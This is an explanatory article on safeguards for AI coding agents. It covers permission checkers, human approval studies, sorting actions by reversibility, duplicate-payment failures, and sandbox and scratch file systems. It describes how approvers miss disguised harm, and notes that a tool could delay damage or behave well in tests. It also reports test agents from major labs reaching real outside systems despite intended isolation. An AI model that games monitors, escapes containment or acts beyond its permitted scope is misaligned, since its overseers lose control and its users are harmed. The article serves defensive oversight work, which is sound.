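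After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the process. The fallback gives a person the cases that were hardest for the checker, and a person who has seen few other requests may pay more attention to them. Anthropic's test did not measure this, because its dangerous command arrived among routine requests without a warning.

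### Judging effects

An automated checker that reads only the command will miss the same problems a person would. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two projects in which an agent proposes the same command to clear out old build files and recompile the program. In one project, the cleaning step deletes a folder of temporary files, but in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. The difference is in a file that the command refers to, so a reviewer can't tell the two apart from the command alone.

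The Caper system runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It first saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works, then runs the command in that container with the network switched off. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted, and condenses this into a short report for a language model to judge. If the model approves, Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the command's output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason for the refusal.

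The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool that the user had asked the agent to run would secretly delete or overwrite a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. The table shows how one approver model performed when given different evidence.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
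| Also a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also a report of the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a report of a command's effects, the approver prevented much of the harm but also blocked most of the harmless commands. When it was given effects predicted from the command and the files it referred to, it prevented more harm but blocked no fewer harmless commands. It could distinguish most of the dangerous tasks from their harmless counterparts only when the command was actually run.

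The researchers also replaced Claude Code's built-in checker with Caper. With the same agent and approver model, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Neither model was Anthropic's, so these percentages don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. The tasks also hid the harm where a checker that reads commands would miss it. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, the same change lowered the share from 14.8% to 10.0%.

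A weaker approver model gained less from the evidence. With the report, it blocked 4.9% of harmless twins instead of 53.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. An attacker could also write a program that delays the damage or behaves well when it detects a test environment, but the researchers did not test this.

### What faster checking changes for trials

The approver in Caper took about three seconds for a typical decision, with or without the report of effects. At that speed, an automated checker could answer all fifteen requests in the report job example in under a minute.

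But the checker in Claude Code would have trouble judging the trials. The agent suspects the spreadsheet library because of an error in the logs, but the checker does not receive the logs because they are tool output. If the user only asked the agent to repair the report job, nothing in the conversation mentions downgrading a library on a production server, so the checker might reasonably conclude that the user has not authorized it.

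If the checker mistakenly blocks 0.4% of harmless requests, the chance that it blocks at least one of fifteen is about 6%. The chance is probably higher here, because the 0.4% rate comes from everyday coding, and installing an unlisted version of a library on a production server is less ordinary. If the checker refuses the first three libraries the agent tries to install, Claude Code prompts the user. If nobody is there to respond, as may happen at night, the search ends before any trial has run.

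Caper would handle the request differently. It would install the old library and rerun the job to see the effects before its approver decides. If the approver then refuses, Caper withholds the output, and the agent never learns whether the job finished. When the trial runs in a copy that the company intends to throw away, there is much less reason to require approval before the agent sees the result. The approver also checks whether the effects fit the user's request, so a harmless trial of the wrong library may well pass.

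### When to ask a person

Human approval seems to work better when requests are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each request used plain language to describe an action, such as reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

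Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required. The overreach they approved most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. Excluding that call, they blocked about two thirds of the overreach.

The difference between the 13.6% and 59.6% rates cannot be attributed to plain wording, because more than a third of Yan's actions were out of bounds, which gave people good reason to stay alert, and the session was too short to cause much fatigue. Not every approval was a mistake, either, since someone may be glad of travel insurance they did not request.

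Shortening an already short list had no visible benefit. In a second group, an automated reviewer handled eight of the harmless actions and left the other ten actions to participants, who blocked only 53.9% of those that went too far. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two thirds of the time.

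People try to save their attention for serious requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Having something concrete to inspect may also help. The developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues who examined line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without checking them, but they may simply have been more careful people.

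A person may also know things that are in neither the conversation nor the files. The report server's administrator might remember that the invoicing program shares the spreadsheet library and runs at two in the morning. An agent could find the shared library by searching, but it might not learn that the accounts department is closing its books that night.

The reviewer can use that knowledge only if the request describes the consequences. "Install the previous version of the spreadsheet library" is easy to approve without thinking. In a better request, the agent would write that the change affects the live server, that the invoicing program uses the same library, and that the report job finished in a copy with only this library changed. The reviewer could then ask whether anyone had tried the invoicing program too. Such a request still needs a sceptical reader, because people also overlook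 faults in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an agent and found that they were often highly confident while missing defects that no failed test had revealed.

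## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Reviewers seem to do better with fewer requests, so an operator has to decide which actions to send them. The operator can sort actions by whether anyone could undo them and how much harm they could do in the meantime. This is more useful than sorting them by how dangerous they look, which works poorly because a harmful command can look routine.

### A procedure with four classes

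One action can have several effects, and each effect needs its own answer. For everything that the action could change, reveal or set off, the operator asks three questions in order:

1. Would returning to a snapshot remove the effect completely, without also removing other people's work? If so, rollback can undo it.
2. Has someone prepared and tested an opposite action, and would the harm done before it runs be tolerable? If so, the opposite action can undo it.
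3. Can limits on what the agent can reach keep even the worst version of the effect away from anything that matters? If so, the effect is harmless if contained.

The first "yes" determines the action's class. "Don't know" counts as "no", and if all three answers are "no", a reviewer must approve the action before the agent takes it. An action can go ahead without approval only if none of its effects needs approval and all the precautions are in place.

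In the report job example, suppose the agent installs the old spreadsheet library in a scratch copy of the server. Only the copy changes, so rollback can undo the installation. The agent might also suspend the copy's nightly schedule before a trial so that the job doesn't start during it. The opposite action is to restore the saved schedule. If the agent does this late, the copy misses a scheduled test run at worst.

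Rerunning the job sends an email, which nobody can unsend, but the email is harmless if the copy can deliver mail only to a test mailbox. Sending the corrected report to the managers still needs approval.

An action's class depends on where it happens. On the production server, restoring a snapshot could also erase orders that arrived after the snapshot. The agent could instead reverse the installation by reinstalling the newer library, but the invoicing program might fail first. The installation therefore needs approval on the production server but not in the copy.

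Moving only some of the steps into an easier class saves less time. In the earlier estimate, dropping every approval except the final review cut the search from 85 minutes to 25. If each download still needs approval, a trial takes seven minutes and the search takes 50.

### Making sure the undo works

In *GOEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge what an action did than to judge the code before it runs. They compared this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but conceded that checking the process might be better for something like an audit report.

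Letting an agent act and judging the result afterwards is reasonable only if a bad result does limited damage. The program GoEx therefore undoes actions where it can and otherwise restricts what the agent can access. For example, an agent that may read email but not send it can't email a confidential message to the wrong person.

GoEx can use Git, a version control system, to undo changes to files. For many databases, it can use a transaction, which keeps changes provisional until someone commits them. Transactions reliably restore the earlier state, but they slow the database down and can make other users wait.

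GoEx can also ask a language model to write a command that reverses an action. This extends undo to services that have no version history, but Patil and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to work. Even undoing a chat post by deleting it can go wrong, because the delete command may also require the number of messages to remove.

For files and databases, GoEx first tries the action and then its undo in a container, and checks whether the original state returns. The test database is a minimal version that the model also writes, so the test could miss problems that appear only in the full one. For web services, GoEx records whether each undo worked and allows the model to be wrong about each one at most once. One failed undo may be acceptable for a chat message but not for a customer's records.

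An undo that usually works may still be too unreliable for a long search. If a model's opposite actions undo its trials 95% of the time, then after four failed trials there is about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) that at least one undo has failed and left changes behind.

Some actions destroy the information needed to reverse them. For example, no command can restore a deleted database unless someone saved its contents first. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses this by building each tool in three parts: one saves whatever the reversal will need, one performs the action, and one can restore the earlier state. The tool for deleting a database would first save its structure and rows.

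CoAgent coordinates several agents that work on the same system at once. In a test on 71 cloud-operations tasks, a language model built 25 tools for the agents as they worked. Twelve made changes, and the model found a workable reversal for each. Agents with these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents that used an ordinary command line. Lyu and colleagues say the agents did better mostly because the tools pointed them towards likely faults, so the result isn't evidence that being able to undo actions helps agents solve problems.

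CoAgent also deletes the saved data once the agent's work is committed. External emails and payments can't be reversed, so CoAgent makes an agent wait to send them until the agents ahead of it have committed their work. Waiting prevents conflicts between agents, but it doesn't replace approval, because nobody checks whether the payment is a good idea.

### Labelling actions in advance

An operator can save time by classifying common actions once instead of every time an agent proposes them. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) does this for agents that repair cloud applications made up of many small services. The agents can propose only seven kinds of action, each with an "effect type" that determines how the system recovers if something goes wrong.

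Adding capacity is reversible, because the system can remove the same amount. Diverting traffic away from a service is compensatable, which means the plan must include the step that brings the traffic back. A service restart is classed as restartable, because the system can safely try again if it fails. The system blocks irreversible actions, such as deleting a database table, unless a human operator separately authorizes them.

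The share of cases in which agents caused harm fell from 77% to 4% in simulation and from 90% to zero in tests on running applications. However, the system also limited the agents to services connected with the fault, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from the labels. None of the seven actions installs a package, but an operator could add an action that does by specifying how to reverse it and which resources it affects.

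Bindschaedler warns that a reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it. For example, a restart that works perfectly can still interrupt a customer's payment. In records from Alibaba's systems, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and a maximum of 177. This is why the second question in the procedure is about interim harm.

### Taking a package installation apart

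Fu and colleagues suggest a simpler scheme with three tiers of permission. The lowest tier covers reading, such as browsing code and analysing logs. The sandbox tier covers edits, tests and temporary package installs in an isolated workspace. The highest tier covers network access, credentials, deployment, publishing packages and destructive changes to files, and a person must approve each action in it.

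This is a sensible default, but installing a package can fall into two tiers. The temporary installation belongs in the sandbox tier, while downloading the package normally requires network access, which needs human approval. An operator can resolve the conflict by assessing the installation and the download separately. The table assumes the agent is working in a scratch copy.

| Effect of the installation | Class | Precaution |
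|---|---|---|
| Writes files and may replace other packages | Undone by rollback | Take a snapshot first |
| May run install scripts | Harmless if contained | Run without administrator rights and prefer prebuilt packages |
| Can read secrets on the machine | Harmless if contained | Keep production credentials out of the copy |
| Contacts the network | Harmless if contained | Allow connections only to an approved package source |
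| May touch outside services | Harmless if contained; otherwise needs approval | Block the services or replace them with test versions |

File changes are easy to undo. Rollback removes the old library and restores any packages that pip replaced, so the agent doesn't need to work out what changed.

Install scripts are harder to assess because they can do anything the account running them can do. Prebuilt packages reduce this risk, since pip can install them without running the package's build code. But the report job will run the library's code when it starts, and a malicious library could do no harm during installation and then read the machine's passwords later. The precautions therefore have to stay in place for the rerun too.

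Rollback can't undo a leaked password. Changing the password prevents further use, but it doesn't recover data someone has already copied. In its guide to isolating Claude Code, Anthropic warns that any environment with outgoing network access can leak data the agent can read. Removing secrets from the environment and restricting its network access each reduce the risk, and doing both leaves one protection in place if the other fails.

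Sometimes the agent needs a credential to do its work. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a separate program keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issues more limited credentials for use inside. For the report job, the copy could have a password that opens only a test database.

Secrets can also leave through the agent. Anthropic points out that isolation doesn't change what goes to the model, so the company running the model still receives the files the agent reads. Customers' orders in a scratch copy may therefore reach that company even if the network rules work perfectly.

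An approved package source is a store, usually run by the company, that holds only packages somebody has accepted. It prevents the installer from fetching arbitrary code, though a person can still accept a bad package. It may lack the old version the agent needs. The search would take the 50 minutes estimated above if someone had to approve each missing version as the agent reached it, but 30 minutes if one five-minute approval at the start added older versions of all three suspect libraries.

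Publishing a package is harder to undo than installing one, even though the commands can look similar. Other people may download a faulty package within minutes, and withdrawing it doesn't remove their copies, so publishing needs approval beforehand.

### Effects that happen twice

Rollback restores only the state that the snapshot contains. If the agent has also changed something elsewhere, rollback can erase the agent's record of that change but leave the change in place. The agent may then make the same change again.

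Suppose the agent has permission to rerun the repaired report job on the production server. The job emails the managers, then crashes before it records that the email went out. If the agent restores the server to its earlier state and runs the job again, the managers receive two reports. If the job sent a payment instead of a report, the company would pay twice.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this problem with a simulated bank. The agent made a transfer and was then restored to a state from before the transfer. The bank could recognize a repeated transfer by its reference number, but the restored agent generated a new number, so the bank treated the request as new. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did.

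The experiment shows that a standard protection against duplicates can fail with agents. Ordinary programs are usually written to send the same request when they retry, but a language model writes its request anew each time and may change details. The experiment was small and used a single model, and the researchers set it up to provoke the failure, so it doesn't show how often duplicates occur in ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured each outside action happened exactly once.

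Restoring an agent can also bring back a one-time approval that it has already used. In the simulation, a service that only checked whether the approval was genuine accepted both attempts to reuse one, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

The remedy in both cases is to keep a record that rollback can't erase. Zheng and colleagues propose recording every irreversible action outside the snapshot and having a language model compare later requests with that record. If the agent requests the same payment again, it receives the original result, and no second payment goes through. They haven't built this system, and the model making the comparison could be wrong.

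Few researchers seem to have worked on the problem. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works they classified dealt with rollback. This count gives only a rough idea of the wider field because it covers only their own collection. They also warn that an agent that restores its own records without tracking outside effects may repeat a payment.

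### When the confirmation gets lost

An effect can also happen twice without any rollback. The agent asks a service to make a payment, the service makes it, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and can't tell whether the payment went through.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in this situation on 12 tasks, including renewing a subscription, making a bank transfer and changing a database's structure. It ran each task with and without the lost confirmation to separate failures to recover from failures to do the task at all. The main study used two small open-weight models and 2,880 pairs of runs.

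The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks when no confirmation was lost. On those tasks, they recovered from a lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. When the system simply retried after an error, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate effect.

The usual protection is to attach a key to each request so that the service can recognize a repeat. Adding keys raised the recovery rate from 42.8% to 53.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from zero to 24 percentage points, and the result was far from statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. The thousands of runs repeat the same 12 tasks, so they are weak evidence about other tasks.

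Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, also often repeated actions. With simple retries, 65.6% of Gemini's runs and 51.3% of GLM's produced a duplicate. Keys raised their combined recovery rate by 11.7 points, with an adjusted p-value of 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The average combines services with very different results. Only three of the 12 tasks used services that recognized the keys, and on those tasks keys prevented every duplicate. On five tasks whose services had no protection, every retry produced a duplicate, with or without a key. When Sah and colleagues made all the services recognize keys, the commercial models recovered 97.2% of the time and produced no duplicates. The operator therefore has to find out whether the service checks for repeats, because a key does nothing if the service ignores it.

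The agent can also check whether the action has already happened before retrying. The researchers added this method after the main study and tested it with the commercial models on four tasks. The table shows the percentage of runs that recovered, grouped by when the failure occurred.

| Time of failure | Simple retry | Retry with a key | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77.2 | 77.4 | 76.9 |
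| Partway through the change | 0 | 0 | 25.9 |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43.1 | 46.0 | 75.0 |

If nothing has changed yet, retrying is safe and the other methods add little. If the change is complete, checking first helps a lot. Half-finished changes are the hardest to repair. Checking first worked on only one of the four tasks with such changes. In the others, the agent either couldn't see what had happened or had no suitable way to repair it.

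A command that reverses a complete change may fail on a partial one, so the operator should also test the reversal after an interruption. If that test isn't possible and the damage could be serious, the action needs approval. *UndoBench* used only simulated services, and real ones may take longer to show whether a change has gone through.

### Checking the containment

Most effects of installing a package are harmless only if the containment works. If it has a gap, the agent may be taking actions that should have had approval. The developers of the leading models have themselves relied on faulty containment. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organizations during tests that were supposed to be isolated. In August, OpenAI published a report on a test in which its agents had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

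An operator should therefore test containment before relying on it. The sandbox built into Claude Code, for example, restricts shell commands, but the agent's file-editing tools and any connected tool servers run outside it. Someone who tested only shell commands might wrongly conclude that the whole agent was contained. Anthropic offers a separate program that can contain all of these, but it starts with default settings if it can't find the operator's settings file. The company warns users not to take "a clean start as proof your settings loaded".

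For the report job, the operator could put a dummy file outside the permitted folders and confirm that neither the shell nor the file-editing tools can read it from the scratch copy. The operator could also try to connect to an outside address, which should fail, and email a colleague who is expecting the test. The email should arrive only in the test mailbox. These checks take a few minutes and are worth repeating whenever the settings change. They cover only the routes somebody thought to test, so production passwords should stay out of the copy even if every check passes.

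## Building a scratch environment for files and programs

A scratch environment is useful only if the report job crashes there for the same reason as on the production server. It also has to keep the trials away from that server. These aims conflict, because a close copy of the production server is also likely to contain its passwords, customer data and network connections.

An operator can choose among several methods, which differ in how much they copy and how they handle changes.

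| Method | What it captures | What can escape | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh container | Changes to the container's own files and programs | Network traffic and changes to shared folders | Rebuilding the parts of production that matter |
| Private view over the live machine | File changes from one command or session | Network traffic, including the contents of real files | A short setup for each command |
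| File system that stages every change | File changes, recorded command by command | Network traffic and changes to outside services | Installing the file system and reviewing the changes |
| Live copy of running programs | Files, programs and their memory | Network traffic and changes to outside services | A special container system and extra memory |

None of these methods can take back an email or a leaked password, so the precautions for irreversible effects still apply.

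### Starting from a fresh container

A container starts from an image, a template that holds files and programs. The container can't access the host machine's files unless the operator shares them. When the operator deletes the container, every change inside it disappears, but changes to a shared folder remain because they were made to the host's own files.

The operator has to rebuild whatever part of production causes the crash. For the report job, this means at least the program, its settings, and the exact versions of Python and the libraries the program uses. A list of Python packages would leave out the server's language settings, which can affect how programs read dates. If the unchanged job finishes normally in the container, something that contributes to the crash is missing, and trials there can't identify it.

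OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex in containers and divides each task into two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install the packages the user has specified. The system then removes any secrets that setup needed, and the agent starts working, offline by default. This suits a search with few suspects, because setup could download older versions of all three libraries. If the agent later suspected a fourth library, it couldn't download that one unless somebody had enabled internet access.

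Containers are also awkward to adjust. Docker, a widely used container system, fixes a container's file access when the container starts, so the operator has to create a new container to expose another folder.

### Running an installation in a private view

A private view of the live machine avoids the work of rebuilding it. A program in the view sees the machine's files, but its changes go to a separate folder. The Linux command `try` creates such a view. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues describe it in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, a paper presented in 2026 at OSDI, an operating-systems conference.

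The command uses a Linux feature called OverlayFS, which lays an empty, writable folder over the real files and presents the two to programs as one ordinary disk. A program that reads an unchanged file gets the real one. When the program changes a file, OverlayFS puts the new version in the writable folder. When the program deletes a file, OverlayFS adds a marker that hides the original.

One of the paper's examples is the installer for the programming language Rust, which people usually download and run with a one-line command. The user changes the end of that command so that the script runs under `try`. The download happens outside the view. `try` then creates the view, in this case with the system's password file hidden, and runs the installer.

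When the installer finishes, `try` lists the changed files. In this invented case, the installer has added a folder for Rust, modified a folder named .cargo and deleted the user's work folder. The user can apply all, some or none of these changes. Here the user keeps only the new Rust folder, which `try` moves to the real disk. The user doesn't need to restore the work folder because the installer never deleted it from the real disk.

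Choosing among changes can break an installation, though. Rust normally puts its commands in .cargo, so this user may now have the language's files without the commands that run them. Lamprou and colleagues acknowledge that a partial selection can be inconsistent, for example if someone accepts a file but rejects its folder. The captured changes can stay on disk, so the user can make a different selection later. With a library, accepting or rejecting the whole installation is usually safer.

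For the report job, the agent could install the old spreadsheet library under `try` and save the changes under a name without applying them. It could then rerun the job in a second view layered on top of the saved changes. The list of changed files would show whether pip had also replaced the table library. If the job still crashed, the agent could discard the saved changes and start the next trial from the server's real files, which would prevent the residue described earlier.

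A list of changed files can be long, since one library may contain hundreds of files. `try` can leave chosen paths out of the list, and an optional add-on sends the list to a language model for a summary. The summary is easier to read, but the reviewer then depends on it to include anything unusual.

By default, the view does not isolate network traffic. With the network on, the report job would read the live database and email the managers, as it does on a normal night. The user can turn the network off, but then the job couldn't reach the database or send email, and pip couldn't download anything. The report job needs a network rule that allows connections only to a test database and a test mailbox.

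`try` is designed to protect against accidents, not hostile code written to get around it. Its evaluation did include five software projects with planted code that tried to copy the system's password file into a public document. The copying failed when the password file was hidden. But the person running the test knew which file to hide, and a user who installs an unfamiliar library may not.

To test code from strangers, an operator could run `try` inside a container, which `try` supports. The container would limit what a malicious library could reach, and `try` would let the operator quickly reset the files between trials. The container still needs the network restrictions described earlier.

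Programs can also behave differently under `try`. They appear to run as the administrator but can't switch to another user or work with other users' files. They can ignore some restrictions on writing files, so a job that fails in production because it can't write to a folder might succeed in the view. Programs in the view can't send signals to programs outside it, so the agent couldn't use the view to test restarting the real mail service.

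`try` adds little time to a job like this one. A command that does almost nothing took 165 milliseconds under `try`, mostly to set up and remove the view. Five scripts that a language model wrote for tasks such as sorting and compressing files took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as without `try`. Across all 25 tests, `try` was between 1.1 and 226 times as fast as Docker. Docker's times included copying files into and out of a new container for each run, and the largest gap came from a search through a million files. An agent that keeps one container for several trials would lose much less time by using Docker.

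### Staging every change

When an agent runs many commands and something breaks, it needs to know which command was responsible. Version control can help with source code, but Git tracks only chosen files inside a project and would miss a library installed elsewhere on the machine. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent could delete.

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to cover every file that an agent's commands can reach. It is a Linux file system that sits on top of the existing one. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original unchanged. Later commands read the new version, so an agent can install a library with one command and use it with the next.

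After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can go back to them if it undid the wrong step, and the user can see what the agent tried.

At the end, the user reviews the accumulated changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit anything itself.

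A snapshot can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS can also pause a command when it tries to open a sensitive file. Suppose the agent builds a program that depends on a malicious library, and the library tries to read the user's login key. YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the file's path, the type of access and the program's name. The user can refuse once or set a rule for the future. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access.

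A question about a login key is much easier for the user to answer than one about a build command that looks harmless, and it comes up only if a program tries to open the key. The user can set rules for whole folders and make exceptions inside them. The agent cannot change the rules or answer the questions.

In the report job, the agent would see after the first installation that pip had replaced two libraries, even though the agent had asked for only one. It could return to the snapshot from before the installation and test the database driver with the original table library. YoloFS would not stop the job from emailing the managers or changing a database on another server, because those effects happen outside the file system.

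YoloFS requires a component for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and the published version supports only two kernel releases. Once installed, it adds little delay. In its developers' tests, reading and writing a large file ran within about 2% of normal speed. In a longer test, repeatedly editing and rebuilding the Linux kernel took about as long as usual, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

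### Whether agents notice the damage

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would use this information to correct themselves. They wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command also did hidden damage. For example, one command was supposed to check the code for errors but deleted source files. In some projects, the agent could read the harmful script before running it, while in others the harmful code was in a compiled program whose source code was not available.

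Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it took the compiled program apart, found the problem and asked the user what to do. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks, although the researchers had not told it to look for anything. In one of these, it saw that an error checker had deleted two files, judged this unusual and returned to the previous snapshot.

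The agent accepted the damage in the remaining three tasks because it looked like part of the job:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but treated it as normal for a deployment.
- An installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults. The agent decided that these were safe and expected for an installation.
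- A program for repairing settings reset two files. The agent read both and took the changes for the repairs it had asked for.

The agent did well when a command changed something unrelated to its purpose, but badly when the command changed the right kind of file in the wrong way. Hidden code does not explain these failures, since the deployment script was one of the easiest to read.

A search for a faulty library resembles the second of these failures. People expect an installation to replace packages, so an agent may see that the table library has changed and ignore it. The agent should compare the changes with what it asked for rather than with what is normal for an installation.

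In all three tasks, the original files were safe until a user committed the staged changes, but the experiment did not test whether users would notice the damage. A person who reads that a deployment deleted some files may come to the same conclusion as the agent.

The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code. The researchers kept them small so that agents could more easily inspect the code and notice unexpected effects. Two deleted files are easy to spot in a project with a handful of files, but they might go unnoticed in a list of several hundred files from a library installation.

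### Whether users get fewer questions

A second experiment counted how often each agent had to stop for the user. It used 112 tasks, each with a single operation, such as reading, copying or deleting a file. Some of the files were inside the project folder and some were outside it.

| Agent | Questions per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0.4 | 99% |
| Claude Code | 0.9 | 98% |
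| Codex | 0.4 | 100% |
| Copilot | 1.3 | 96% |
| Gemini | 2.2 | 75% |

Codex did as well as YoloFS without using a new file system. Both let the agent work freely inside the project folder and stopped it mainly when it tried to access files elsewhere. Codex first ran each command in its sandbox and asked the user only if the sandbox blocked it, so it needed 1.8 commands per task instead of 1.1.

YoloFS's prompts were about files, while Codex's were about commands, one of them 330 characters long. The experiment couldn't show which kind of prompt people answer better, because a program approved every request and, where possible, chose not to be asked again.

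The count also leaves out the final review that YoloFS requires. If a user reviewed each of these one-step tasks separately, the average would be 1.4 interactions, more than with Claude Code alone. YoloFS therefore saves attention only when one review covers many commands. A search with several trials would qualify, but the experiment included no such tasks.

### Testing several fixes in parallel

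An agent with three suspected causes can test them at the same time if each trial has its own branch. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, describe BranchFS, a file system that creates such branches without administrator rights. BranchFS copies a file into a branch only when a program first changes that file, so creating a branch takes about a third of a millisecond whether the original folder holds 100 files or 10,000.

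The original folder is read-only while branches exist. The first branch to commit applies its changes to the original, and BranchFS invalidates the others because they started from a version that is now out of date. This avoids the difficulty of merging conflicting changes. Committing takes 0.3 milliseconds for one kilobyte of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for a megabyte.

For the report job, the agent could restore a different library in each of three branches and run the job in all of them. Accepting the first success is a good way to get a working program, but it can hide the cause of the crash. If the branch with the restored table library succeeded first, BranchFS would discard the branch with the old database driver, which might have succeeded a few seconds later. Success in both branches would suggest that the crash comes from how the driver and the table library work together. A companion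 program, BranchContext, has a mode that runs every candidate before committing the one with the highest score, so the agent could compare all three.

Unlike YoloFS, BranchFS does not reserve commits for the user, so its branches should start from a scratch copy. The winning trial then changes only that copy, and a reviewer can still decide what goes to production.

BranchFS rolls back changes to files, but not network traffic or the effects of messages between programs. Some edits can also affect files outside the branch. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, and if it gives the full path of a file outside the branch, an agent that edits the linked file will change the original.

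Discarding a branch's files also doesn't reliably stop the programs that were using them. Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux system call, `branch()`, to handle files and programs together. It would create the branches and start a program in each one. When one branch committed, the kernel would stop every program in the others. An option would prevent programs in different branches from interfering with one another. Wang and Zheng had not yet built `branch()` when they published the paper, so they measured only BranchFS.

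Their own tests and those by Zhong and colleagues give different impressions of its speed. The table shows speeds as a percentage of the normal file system's.

| Test | Wang and Zheng | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file from start to end | 19%, or 82% with a faster mode for unchanged files | 38% from memory, 97% from disk |
| Writing a file from start to end | 110%, or 125% in the faster mode | 15% |

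Part of the difference comes from the tests. BranchFS runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel, and many file requests have to go through it as an extra step. Zhong and colleagues used requests one-sixteenth the size of those in the BranchFS developers' test, so they needed many more to read the same amount of data. In the developers' test, BranchFS wrote faster than normal because it does not force data onto the disk until the branch commits. The two groups also used different machines, and each tested a system it had an interest in.

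The slowdown was much worse in a realistic job. When Zhong and colleagues used BranchFS to build the Linux kernel, it added more than two minutes to a build that normally takes 20 seconds, and a bug then stopped the rest of the test. Wang and Zheng argue that BranchFS is fast enough because agents spend most of their time waiting for the language model, which takes up to ten seconds to respond. Their argument is reasonable for the report job, which writes one spreadsheet, but less convincing for an agent that compiles large programs, where an extra two minutes per trial would be far more than the time saved by creating branches quickly.

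### Copying programs while they run

A copy of a program's files leaves out whatever the running program holds in memory. This matters if the program takes a long time to start or fails only after hours of work. Docker can save a container's files, but a new container made from them has to start its programs again.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA that copies a whole running container, including its programs, memory, files and internal network state. It builds on gVisor, a program that imitates the Linux kernel. Because gVisor keeps its own records of every program in the container, the system can copy them without administrator rights or changes to the real kernel. The copies share memory at first, and the system duplicates a small block only when one of them changes it.

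The researchers tested it on software for designing chips. The usual way to copy a session was to save it to disk, start the software again and load the saved session, which took 86.5 seconds for one design. A live copy took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design, the time fell from 186 seconds to three. Six sessions with the larger design used 40.9 gigabytes of memory as live copies, even after each had made its own changes, and 62.4 gigabytes as separate programs.

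In another test, ten rounds of checking repairs to a large design took 2.5 hours instead of 23.7. On small designs, where the software started quickly, the system cut the time by only about half.

Chip-design software is an especially favourable case because it starts slowly and holds a lot of data that rarely changes. The tests also replayed fixed sequences of commands without a language model, so the times exclude any delay from the model, and the results don't show whether an agent would use the copies well.

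The report job would gain little from this, since it starts from scratch every night. A live copy could mislead the agent, because a running Python program has already loaded its libraries into memory, and replacing their files on disk normally has no effect until the program restarts. The agent would have to copy the container before the job started. Copying could still save time if the container also held a test database that took an hour to load. Loading it once and copying the container for each of five trials would save about four hours.

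TimeTravelContainer can copy only containers that already run under it, so an agent couldn't use it on a production program started in the usual way. A live copy also includes any passwords the program holds in memory, but it can't include the state of a mail service or database that runs elsewhere.

### When a sandbox blocks a command

Claude Code and Codex both offer a sandbox, which is simpler to set up than any of these methods. A sandbox limits where a command can make changes, but it does not create a copy. A command that is allowed to write to the project folder changes the real files there, and the sandbox can't restore them. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* notes that commands can read almost the whole computer by default, so an operator has to block access to secrets separately.

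When Anthropic introduced its sandbox in 2025, it reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. It did not publish the number of sessions or explain how it made the comparison. The figure also does not measure whether agents did less harm.

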